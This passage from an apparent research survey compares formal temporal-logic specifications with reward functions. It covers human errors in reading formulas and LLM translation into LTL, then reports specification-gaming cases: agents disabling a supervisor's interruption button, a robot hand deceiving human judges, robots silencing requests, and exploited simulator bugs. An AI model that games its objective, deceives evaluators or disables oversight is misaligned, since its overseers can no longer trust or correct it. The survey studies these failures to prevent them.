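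exp( n [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

provided that p is at least q, and is 0 otherwise. Since p can be less than 1, the method tolerates some failed demonstrations. If every demonstration satisfies φ, the expression reduces to (1/q)ⁿ, so success counts for more when it is unlikely to happen by chance.

Suppose 95% of the random runs that satisfy the first formula also miss the rug because it is so far away. Three demonstrations then support the rug clause by a factor of only (1/0.95)³, or about 1.17. If the rug were in the middle of the floor and only half of those runs missed it, the factor would be 8. The factor is never below 1, so the demonstrations are never evidence against an extra clause that they all satisfy. A formula that allows only the demonstrated runs would score highest, so the engineer has to exclude it through the prior or the list of candidates.

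Later work improved both the demonstrator model and the search. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) represents the environment with compact decision diagrams, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) searches infinite sets of candidate specifications by solving a series of problems like the one in the table, such as finding a small automaton that fits a set of labelled traces.

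A program could instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a Markov reward from the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did this for a robot that had to reach a charging tile without touching lava. In the original grid, the best route under the learned reward avoided the lava. After they removed one charging tile, the best route under the same reward went through it. A formula that forbids lava would still forbid it in the new grid, but this is an advantage only if the inference finds the lava constraint and doesn't add constraints that aren't part of the task.

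### Asking people to compare runs

*Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Ameesh Shah, 2026) combines membership queries with preference queries, which ask a person which of two runs is better. Shah cites evidence that people find comparisons easier and make fewer mistakes on them, although each answer is less informative. His method keeps a set of specifications that fit the answers so far and looks for the query that would eliminate the largest number of wrong ones. The engineer assigns a relative burden to each type of query, and the method can discard answers that contradict each other, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

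Comparisons alone aren't enough to identify the specification. If a person prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, both may be acceptable, or neither. But if the person also says that the slow delivery is acceptable, and never prefers an unacceptable delivery to an acceptable one, the fast one must be acceptable too. On seven small benchmark automata, adding comparisons made little difference to the number of membership queries for the simpler automata but reduced it more for the complicated ones.

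### Can a reader check the result?

Researchers often present learned specifications as interpretable. Corazza and colleagues, for example, say that learning the smallest machine helps people understand an unclear reward. A small machine is easier to read, but it can leave out part of the task.

Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can enter only after it has been to the coffee machine. The smallest reward machine that fits every trace gives a reward for reaching the office and omits the coffee step. A reader who knows that the task is to deliver coffee will spot the omission, but one who is using the reward machine to find out what the task is will see a simple diagram with nothing obviously wrong. If someone later adds a second door that the robot can use without going to the coffee machine, a robot trained with this reward machine will arrive without coffee.

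More data from the same building can't fix this, because no run there distinguishes the two machines. With unlimited exploration and correct labels, a learner can use rewards to identify how a machine treats every trace that its environment can produce. Those rewards provide no evidence about traces that become possible only when the environment changes, and those traces are often why people want a specification.

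A machine can also work well without describing the task correctly. When Parac and colleagues made all three detectors in the coffee task unreliable, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct hand-made one. The learned machines were less likely to end a run because of a false detection, so they partly reflected an adaptation to faulty detectors rather than the task itself.

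Engineers have even less to inspect when a recurrent network learns its own memory. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) trained such networks on tasks governed by hidden automata and tested whether a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from the network's activity. For automata in which no input leads two different states to the same next state, the classifier failed in 86 of 103 cases. Most of the agents in those 86 cases also earned little reward, but a few earned a lot, so a high reward doesn't prove that a network has learned the task's structure.

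An engineer can test an explicit machine by running it on an invented trace, such as one in which the robot enters the office without coffee, and checking whether it gives a reward. This can expose a missing condition that no recorded run would reveal. But the engineer has to think of the right trace and know what the answer should be. Choosing traces on which the remaining candidate specifications disagree, as Shehab and colleagues and Ameesh Shah do, helps the engineer find a useful trace but not decide what the answer should be. It also can't help if the correct specification isn't among the candidates.

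## Human and language-model authors of specifications

An engineer who tests a learned machine on an invented trace has to read the machine correctly, and one who starts from scratch has to write a formula that means what they intend. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how well people do this. The work began after a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Nobody else seemed to notice, although some of the audience knew the logic.

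### How people misread formulas

Greenman and colleagues ran four surveys between 2020 and 2022. Three were of students on an applied logic course (90, 57 and 11 people), and one was of 29 researchers, most of them in formal methods. The students in the first survey wrote questions for each other, and the most revealing ones went into the later surveys. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

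| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

People did better at deciding whether a given trace satisfies a given formula than at writing formulas, which is the task engineers can least avoid. On the trace task, about 12% of the students' answers in 2021 and 3% of the researchers' were errors that fit a known misconception.

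The main errors are easy to show with one formula each:

| Formula | Common misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| red → X X X red | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | This holds for the first step only |
| ¬office U coffee | The robot stays out of the office until it gets coffee, if it ever does | It must also reach the coffee machine at some point |
| red U green | Red goes off when green comes on | Red may stay on |
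| G(red → green) | Whenever red is on, green is on at the next step | Green is on at the same step |
| F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue) | Blue comes on exactly once | Blue is on for a last time, and may have been on before |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". In the office, request → F delivered covers only a request at the first step, so a robot can satisfy it while ignoring every later request. The formula for visiting a petrol station exactly once, ¬petrol U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol), avoids the error in the last row because it rules out any visit before the one it describes.

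Some students added an unnecessary operator, as in (G red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues, who specialize in such errors, call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the usual definition of "until" it is true whenever the red light is off at the start.

The error rates are somewhat too high as a measure of misunderstanding. In 2021, 18 of the students' 285 formulas were correct for a different but reasonable reading of the English. The instructions also told students to check only the syntax of their formulas, whereas an engineer could use a tool to explore what a formula means. But some students gave correct answers despite a misconception. A student who writes (x U y) ∧ F y probably doesn't know that "until" already guarantees y.

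In a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the surveys to LTLf and again found mistakes, even among experts.

### Judging whether a specification is safe

Judging whether a specification is good enough to use is harder than reading one formula against one trace, because an engineer has to consider every run that the specification allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this judgment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 signal temporal logic specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game. It was invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if some plan satisfied it and still lost.

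Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants made most of their mistakes on specifications that allowed a loss, which they tended to accept. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. In the office example, someone checking F(coffee ∧ F office) this way would picture a careful delivery and approve the formula, although it also allows a delivery that breaks every decoration on the way. This bias is especially harmful in safety checks, which are meant to find bad runs.

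Siu and colleagues showed participants the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with score (0.28). The familiar participants were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though this result is tentative because it comes from 13 people. Participants received at most a short introduction with practice questions, so the study doesn't show what proper training in checking specifications could achieve. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work by Vinter on another specification language, Z, which found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

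Participants were new to the game and had little at stake, so the 45% is not an estimate of how engineers perform on their own systems. But it is more evidence than the field had before. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

Both studies weaken the argument that formulas are easy to state and check. They don't show that reward functions are any easier, because neither tested how well people write or read them for the same tasks.

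### Templates, pictures and tutors

One remedy is to have engineers fill in templates such as "after P, always Q" instead of writing formulas themselves. A tool then supplies the formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) notes that this guarantees a correct formula for any requirement that fits a template, but that complex nested requirements fit none. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) adds that engineers have to learn the template language and the cases where it fails.

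Other tools show what a formula means. Ltl2timeline draws it as a timeline, and Newcomb and Ochoa recommend this to non-experts, although they did not test whether it helps them. The STL Debugger, which *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes, generates example signals for a formula so that its author can see where it differs from what they intended, revise it and check again. Its developers used it to formalise dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they were trained in logic, but this is their own experience rather than a controlled comparison. Siu and colleagues also suggest pairing specifications with example runs, or asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer.

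Some teaching tools target these misconceptions. The tutor in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) draws on the catalogue of known errors and adapts its exercises to each learner. *Tempus fugit* (2026) describes a game in which spells are formulas about the past and a table shows the trace of rounds played so far. The game deliberately gives no help in reading the formulas, because players who understand more of them win at higher levels.

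Better names may help too. Students misunderstood *after*, one LTL-based language's word for "next". Greenman and colleagues changed it to *next_state* for the 2022 survey, and their data suggest that the change helped.

### From English to a formula

With a language model, the engineer can write English and leave the formula to a program. Translation systems differ in detail, but a full one has five steps:

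1. **Extract the propositions.** In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the program must recognise that "it" is the asset and "there" is 24th avenue. When English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, asked GPT-4o to replace such phrases with placeholders, it also dropped the word "eventually". Their own method only attaches a number to each word, so it can't change the sentence.
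2. **Generate the formula.** A language model produces it one token (a word or symbol) at a time. English and colleagues allow only tokens that the grammar permits next, at most 20 instead of some 32,000, which guarantees a grammatical formula.
3. **Check the syntax.** A parser rejects malformed output. Many systems also reject formulas that no trace satisfies or that every trace satisfies.
4. **Check equivalence.** Given a reference formula ψ, a program can verify that the output φ means the same by showing that neither φ ∧ ¬ψ nor ¬φ ∧ ψ is satisfiable.
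5. **Ask the user** whether the formula matches the intention.

Only researchers with a benchmark can carry out step 4, because it requires a correct reference formula. An engineer who already had that formula wouldn't need a translation, so in practice everything after the syntax check depends on the user.

The syntax check tests little of a formula's meaning. Given the instruction "fetch coffee, bring it to the office, and never step on a decoration", a model might produce F(coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬decoration). This formula is grammatical, and some traces satisfy it while others don't. But it bans decorations only from the moment the robot reaches the coffee machine, so the robot may step on them on the way there.

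Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) show in *LTLGUARD* that syntactic accuracy can improve while semantic accuracy falls. They added the grammar to the prompt of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and forced its output to obey that grammar. The share of valid formulas rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, but the share with the right meaning fell from 68.5% to 50.0%.

### A formula that passes every check

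Quansah and Bonnah report the widest gap between form and meaning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requirements from 13 technical fields, such as aerospace and medical devices, each with definitions of its propositions. The model writes restricted English, with phrases such as "always" and "in the next state", which a parser converts into LTL. A repair step then tries to correct outputs that fail a check.

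On new requirements, 93.7% of the outputs were grammatical and 86.2% passed all the checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. About one in three formulas that passed every check was therefore right. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed. The model had misplaced the scope of an operator in 41% of them, as in the decoration example, and had confused "until" with a related operator in 28%.

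The last stage of training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the checks and a penalty for needing repairs. This reward doesn't depend on the requirement's meaning, so a model that answered every requirement with "eventually p" would earn the full reward. Equivalence was only 18.2% without this stage, so it helped in this case, perhaps because the model had already learned from correct translations. More training on the same reward could still push the model towards formulas that pass the checks but are unrelated to the requirement.

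### Why other studies report much better results

Other studies from 2026 report far higher accuracy. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues tested language models as the front end of a system that constructs controllers from LTL. Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models on real software requirements.

| Study | Model | Test | Correct |
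|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Their own | 13 technical fields | 27.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same | 15.4% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with added tools | 36 hard sentences | 50.0% to 77.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | Robot instructions | 48.4% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,475 varied formulas | 69.0% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | An older set of simple patterns | 76.2% |
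| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2 | 15 software requirements | 83% |

No study ran one model on all of these tests, so the exact contribution of each cause to the gap can't be determined. But several differences have measurable effects.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test sentences. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the target formula becomes more deeply nested and its automaton larger. The older set in the table has only 42 distinct formulas, so it can't show this. Andresel and colleagues' system looks up similar solved examples and adds them to the prompt. It scored 75.0% when some of those examples shared a structure with the test sentences, and 50.0% when none did.

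Faulty test sentences also lower scores. Bayat and colleagues used language models to paraphrase their sentences, then reviewed the paraphrases that every tested model got wrong. They rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about 10 points.

The task is harder when the model must also match phrases to propositions, which is called grounding. In the test where the model reached 69.0% accuracy, the sentences already contained placeholders such as prop_1. When Bayat and colleagues replaced these with coloured regions and rephrased the sentences as instructions to a robot, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.4%. Quansah and Bonnah's requirements all need grounding, and their system's accuracy fell to 19.3% without the definitions of the propositions.

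The models also come from different generations. The general-purpose models that Quansah and Bonnah tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so their low scores on this test are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform.

Finally, the studies score ambiguous sentences differently. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could refer to times when both are false or when at least one is. A strict test accepts only the benchmark's reading. When Andresel and colleagues also accepted other plausible readings, the score rose from 50.0% to 63.9%. Newcomb and Ochoa judged each formula by hand and let the models choose their own propositions, which avoids penalising harmless differences but makes the results depend on the judges. With only 15 requirements, each one changes the score by almost 7 points.

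Even capable models make some of the same mistakes. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows a manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical answer was G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), which means that if the automatic mode is active and neither condition holds, the override is permitted next. When either condition holds, the left side is false, so the formula allows the override that the requirement forbids. Only 17% of the answers to this requirement were correct.

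Comparing these figures with the 72% of formulas that researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study got right can't show who writes better formulas, because the researchers were given different and mostly shorter sentences.

### Asking the user

When the language model had translated a robot instruction correctly and the software could handle it, Bayat and colleagues' system found a working controller 97% of the time, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas. The main risk is a wrong translation, so the system converts the formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. Fixed rules are safer than a second language model, which might describe what the user intended instead of the formula.

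English is still a poor way to show the scope of temporal operators. Quansah and Bonnah's published rules for their restricted English translate both G(a U b) and (G a) U b as "always, a until b". Their software presumably adds brackets, since its repair step fixes unbalanced ones, but a reader has to notice them. People also tend to approve specifications they should reject, so asking them for confirmation may catch fewer errors than designers hope.

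More specific questions seem to work better. The nl2spec system (2023) shows which part of the sentence produced which part of the formula, so the user can correct one part at a time. According to figures that Andresel and colleagues reproduce, user corrections raised nl2spec's accuracy with OpenAI's Codex model from 44.4% to 86.1% on the 36 hard sentences. Andresel and colleagues also describe LLMon (2025), which produces several interpretations and shows the user traces on which they differ. This uses the task people did best in the surveys, which was judging a single trace.

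### Language models that write reward code

A language model can also skip the formula and write the reward function as a program. Three systems from 2023 established the approach. The best known is *Eureka*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, which used GPT-4 in a loop:

1. The model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
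3. A fitness function, which a person has supplied, scores the policies.
4. The model receives the best candidate's code, along with statistics on how each term of the reward and the fitness score changed during training.
5. The model writes 16 revised versions, and the loop repeats, for five rounds in all.

The statistics matter because a score alone doesn't show what to change. If one term stays constant throughout training, for example, the model can rescale or replace it. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of them, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

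*Text2Reward*, by Xie, Zhao and colleagues, also has a model write reward code, which people can then refine by commenting on the trained robot's behaviour. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, the model only sets the targets and weights of ready-made reward terms, and a planner computes the movements. This method handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model combined ready-made skills.

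Later work changed parts of the loop. *REvolve* (2025) replaces the fitness function with people's judgements of the trained behaviour. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) has the model write the terms of the reward and uses a separate numerical search to set their weights. ARM-FM returns to formal specifications by having a language model write the reward machine as well as the labelling code.

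### Checking code and checking formulas

Reward code has some advantages for human readers, since it uses a notation that engineers already know and its variable names and comments can explain what each term is for. But a person can understand every line without knowing which behaviour earns the most reward, as the office robot's loop at the coffee machine showed.

Each run either satisfies or violates a formula, and a program can compare two formulas and produce a trace on which they differ. Comparing the behaviour that two reward functions encourage requires a model of the environment or a round of training for each function. These are advantages for software more than for people, since no study in this literature has measured whether people find more mistakes in formulas than in reward code.

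*Eureka* selects reward code by its fitness score, so nobody has to read the code. The fitness function is therefore the real specification. Suppose it measures the share of test runs in which the office robot delivers coffee. One candidate reward penalises broken decorations, and its policy delivers on 90% of runs and never breaks any. Another has no such penalty, and its policy delivers on 97% of runs but breaks a decoration on 40%. The loop keeps the second candidate. The model may even remove the penalty from later versions, because the statistics show more deliveries without it.

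An engineer could use the formula F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration as the fitness function, evaluated over each test run. The careful policy then scores 90% and the other at most 60%. The language model's code only has to help the robot learn, while the formula determines what counts as success. But the loop can still select code that leads to harm the formula doesn't cover, such as knocking over a member of staff.

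## Whether formal specifications reduce specification gaming

Agents can game formulas as well as hand-written rewards, but advocates of formal specifications expect them to do so less often. Manganaris and colleagues, for example, list reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, among the weaknesses of ordinary rewards that formal methods might address. Their case needs four premises:

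1. The formula is true of exactly the runs that the designer wants.
2. Each proposition is true exactly when the event it names has happened.
3. Every policy that is optimal for the derived reward is also optimal for the formula.
4. Training finds such a policy.

If all four hold, the agent does what the designer wants as often as any policy could.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the CoastRunners agent that circled instead of finishing the race. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed a high score meant a good race, but the score counts targets hit, not progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats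 and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, that the agent would probably not have circled forever on a track with no lagoon or with its targets in other places. A designer therefore couldn't have found the fault by reading the reward function alone. If the researchers had instead written F finish and given a reward of 1 for crossing the line, circling would have earned nothing, whatever the layout of the track.

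But a boat also satisfies F finish if it circles the lagoon for an hour before finishing, or if it rams all the others and finishes last. The designer can add clauses to close the loopholes they think of, but others may remain. Adding ¬rival U finish, where *rival* means that another boat has crossed the line, would require the agent to win, but ramming the other boats would then help it. Adding G ¬collision would prevent ramming, but the agent could still block a narrow channel without touching anyone.

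### Requests that nobody can make

The formula G(request → F delivered) requires every request to be followed eventually by a delivery. A robot can satisfy it without delivering anything by unplugging the bell people use to make requests, because the formula requires no deliveries if there are no requests. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

The vacuous solution can satisfy the formula more often than the intended one. Suppose each delivery fails 2% of the time and ten requests arrive per day. A robot that attempts every delivery satisfies the formula on about 82% of days (0.98¹⁰), while a robot that unplugs the bell receives no requests and satisfies it every day. Unplugging the bell is then the optimal policy, even if the reward matches the formula perfectly.

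*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* gives a test for vacuity. The test replaces *delivered* with "false", which turns the formula into G ¬request. If a successful run also satisfies this stricter formula, no request occurred and the robot didn't need to deliver anything. The paper applied the test to a simulated taxi that had to visit a certain place after any maintenance warning. Under all three rewards tested, every learned policy avoided the situation that triggers the warning, so no run showed whether the taxi would make the visit.

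In another task, the agent could cross a frozen lake by two equally good routes. One route passed through a square that required the agent to visit a reset square later, and the other avoided that square. With a yes-or-no reward for satisfying the formula, 44 of 50 trained policies relied on avoidance more than comparable policies did on average. A shaped reward with the same optimal policies shifted the average away from avoidance. The solution an agent learns can therefore depend on the choice of reward, which the formula does not specify.

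Avoiding the trigger isn't always gaming. A robot that prevents fires satisfies G(fire → F alarm) vacuously, which is acceptable. The formula about requests has the same form, so whether vacuous satisfaction counts as gaming depends on what people want. A vacuity test can therefore flag cases for an engineer to review, but it can't determine which of them are gaming.

The obvious repairs have drawbacks. The engineer could add G F request, so that a robot that silences the bell fails. But the robot would also fail if nobody wanted coffee, and it might learn to ring the bell itself. Rewarding each answered request could also lead it to ring the bell. Li and colleagues cite a similar example in which a cleaning robot, rewarded for each mess it clears up, may make messes to clean.

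A more precise requirement is that a request must always remain possible (AG EF request in computation tree logic), but checking this requires a model of the office. Without a model, the engineer can generate requests during training in a way the robot can't interfere with.

Vacuity is also a problem for agents that write specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write program specifications, which a verifier checks. The model could pass the verifier with "ensures true", a postcondition that always holds, or "requires false", a precondition that can never be met. *SpecRL* gives such answers no reward, because otherwise the model might learn to write them instead of meaningful specifications that fail verification. A filter can catch these conditions in a program's text, but it would miss the robot's condition, which becomes vacuous through the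 robot's actions.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A GR(1) specification requires its guarantees to hold only if its assumptions hold, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers.

In one example, two robots share a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it never blocks the middle column forever. A sensible controller waits for the other robot to pass, then crosses.

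The synthesis tool slugs found a different solution. Once the other robot has moved to the upper row, the controlled robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there, without ever reaching the upper left corner. The other robot can never visit the lower left corner again, so the assumption is false and the specification is true.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement, which they call non-conflictingness, that the environment must still be able to meet its recurring assumptions whatever has happened so far. In the maze, their algorithm finds the controller that waits and crosses. The worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states and transitions, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. An engineer can't get the same effect by adding a clause to the formula, because the requirement concerns what could still happen, and no condition on individual runs can express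 that.

Other researchers have proposed different repairs. Cooperative synthesis first looks for a controller that ensures both the assumptions and the guarantees, and falls back on weaker requirements if none exists. In obliging games, the controller must meet its guarantees whether or not the environment meets its assumptions, which is harder, and must also leave the environment able to meet those assumptions. Assume-admissible synthesis assumes that the environment pursues its own goals sensibly. Majumdar and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that the environment achieves its goals unless the controller prevents it.

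Non-conflictingness also does not rule out long delays. If one robot lets the other through only once a year, the other can still meet its assumptions, because "infinitely often" has no deadline.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer can prevent some specification gaming by dropping an assumption about the environment from the specification. For example, (G F refill) → (G F delivered) requires a robot to keep delivering coffee only if someone keeps refilling the coffee machine. The robot can satisfy this formula by standing in front of the machine so that nobody can refill it. Controller synthesis needs the refill assumption because a synthesised controller has to work in every modelled environment, including one where nobody ever refills the machine. A learning agent operates in one actual office, where people do refill the machine, so the engineer can specify G F delivered alone. A robot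 that blocks the machine then fails the specification.

### From the formula to the trained agent

Even a formula that matches the designer's intention needs correct labels, and a learning agent can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes or deceive human judges. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. If those judgements had been used to label the proposition *holding*, the run would have satisfied F *holding*.

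A reward derived from a formula can distort it, because discounting may favour a quick but unreliable policy, and a sum of margins can hide a violation. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) presents robustness as a better reward than ones that invite reward hacking, because positive robustness guarantees that a run satisfies its formula. This guarantee covers only the link between reward and formula, so it doesn't help if the designer wrote the wrong formula.

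Training may also fail to find a good policy. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* includes a gridworld in which the agent must reach a goal without taking a punishable shortcut, even when its supervisor is absent. All 50 agents that learned from a yes-or-no reward for satisfying the formula did so only half the time, no better than agents that learned from the task's ordinary reward. All 50 agents that learned from a shaped reward satisfied it every time.

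When success is too rare to learn from, designers tend to return to proxies. The goal of NetHack, a dungeon game, is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect this, so F ascended would be a correct specification. But Dharna and colleagues explain that success is so rare that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing, so researchers usually train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

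An automaton with a stage for each dungeon level would track progress explicitly, so it could reward each new level only once and give the agent nothing for repeated killing. But the designer would still have to choose the stages, and an agent might rush down the levels and be too weak to survive the later ones.

### Bugs in the simulator

Some agents achieve exactly the outcome the designer specified, but by means that should have been impossible. In StarCraft II experiments that Dharna and colleagues describe, teams of agents had to learn to win small battles. In early runs without reward shaping, the agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over and fought for them. These runs satisfy the formula F win ("eventually win"). The researchers fixed the fault by changing how the environment handled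 its boundary.

In a hide-and-seek simulation, some agents learned to ride on boxes because the physics let them move without touching the ground. Others pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the game. A formal specification that only described which agents can see each other would permit both tricks.

A formula can rule out a bug only if it includes a proposition that the bug would affect, but the designer doesn't always have to foresee the exact exploit. A general rule such as G inside, meaning that every object always stays in the play area, would forbid pushing ramps through walls even if nobody had imagined it, but it wouldn't forbid riding on boxes. An ordinary reward function could include the same rule as a penalty.

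### The experiments so far

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how often agents game formal and hand-written objectives when the people writing them are given the same information about the task.

A gridworld test in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* comes closest to answering this question. A supervisor interrupts the agent on half of its runs unless the agent first presses a button that disables the interruption. With the ordinary task reward, which favours pressing the button, 47 of 50 agents learned to press it. With rewards derived from F goal ∧ G ¬button (eventually reach the goal and never press the button), none of the 50 agents did, under either the yes-or-no reward or the shaped one.

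This apparently large effect comes from comparing a formula that explicitly forbids pressing the button with a task reward that has no penalty for it. With F goal alone, pressing the button would have been optimal, because it raises the probability of reaching the goal from 0.5 to 1. An ordinary reward of 1 for the goal with a penalty of more than 0.5 for the button would make not pressing it optimal, but the paper didn't test such a reward. The result therefore shows that it helps to include the button in the objective, but not that it helps to write the objective in temporal logic.

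In 2016, Li and colleagues compared rewards from temporal logic with hand-written ones on simulated robot arms. The policies trained on temporal logic rewards did better, but performance was scored by the formula's robustness. This measure favours policies trained to maximise robustness, and it can't show whether a policy satisfies the formula in an unintended way.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, report that a reward derived from ranked requirements captured the intended behaviour better than other approaches. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) evaluates the same method with a score that is not used in training, which is fairer than scoring every agent by the reward used to train one of them. However, the score comes from the same list of requirements, so it can't reveal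 a requirement that the designer forgot. The alternatives in that comparison also used temporal logic.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) has a more useful design, although it doesn't test a temporal formula. A robot on a 5×5 grid can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that look clean. A true score, which the agent never receives, counts the units of dirt that reach the bin. Osei can therefore measure exactly how much of the agent's apparent success is real.

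The agent trained on the sensor's reward covered two of the four dirty squares and delivered nothing. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending a run with undelivered dirt in hand. The agent trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two units. In this environment, the sensor's gain over a run always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. If a designer capped these events at K, which the experiment did not do, deliveries would be at least the sensor's gain minus K, though a robot that did nothing would also meet this bound.

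The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the second agent also received demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. Osei reports one final policy of each kind, on a single layout. Osei concludes that the second agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt, but the paper's totals include one penalised event. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the run still carrying dirt. Osei also designed the penalty around known exploits, and a designer who added G ¬cover to a formula would be using the same knowledge.

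### A fair control

F finish differs from the boat game's score both in being a formula and in rewarding the outcome rather than events along the way. A reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else would also stop the circling, without a logical formula. If agents game formal objectives less than ordinary rewards, the reason may be that many formal objectives are sparse outcome rewards. A fair test would compare formal objectives with scalar outcome rewards written with equal care.

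The control should also have access to memory. "Give 1 for reaching the goal if the agent has never pressed the button" is ordinary reward code with one stored bit, and it gives the same reward as the yes-or-no version of F goal ∧ G ¬button. Agents trained on the two can therefore differ in behavior only by chance. Any advantage of the formula must come from people and tools, either because people leave fewer loopholes when they write in logic or because they find more loopholes before training.

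### Checking, testing and reuse

Defenders of formal specifications can accept this and argue that formal specifications help because of what people and tools can do with them. Before any training, software can check whether a formula contradicts itself or whether no controller can satisfy it. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) goes further and describes a method for specifications that no controller can meet. The method computes a strategy by which the environment can defeat any controller, proposes assumptions that exclude this strategy, and repeats the process until a controller exists. An engineer might learn in this way that the specification never required anyone to refill the coffee machine. But a controller might make any of the added assumptions false.

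A second advantage is that an engineer can test a formula against traces. For example, the engineer can write down a run in which the boat circles forever and confirm that F finish rejects it. Reward code allows a similar test but requires two runs, since OpenAI's researchers could have compared the score of a circling boat with that of a finishing one. Both tests require someone to think of circling first. With a formula, software can also search for unwanted runs that the formula accepts, such as a run without any requests, and show them to the engineer.

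The best reply may be that engineers can reuse formal clauses. An engineer who has seen an agent disable its off switch can add G ¬button to every later formula. With a scalar reward, the engineer would also have to choose the size of the penalty, which a conjunction doesn't require. In the gridworld, the penalty threshold is 0.5 because the supervisor interrupts half the runs, and it would be 0.9 if the supervisor interrupted nine in ten. A library of clauses could preserve what engineers have learned from earlier failures, but it could also preserve their mistakes, since people who write formulas often misread them and accept faulty ones.

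### An experiment that could settle the question

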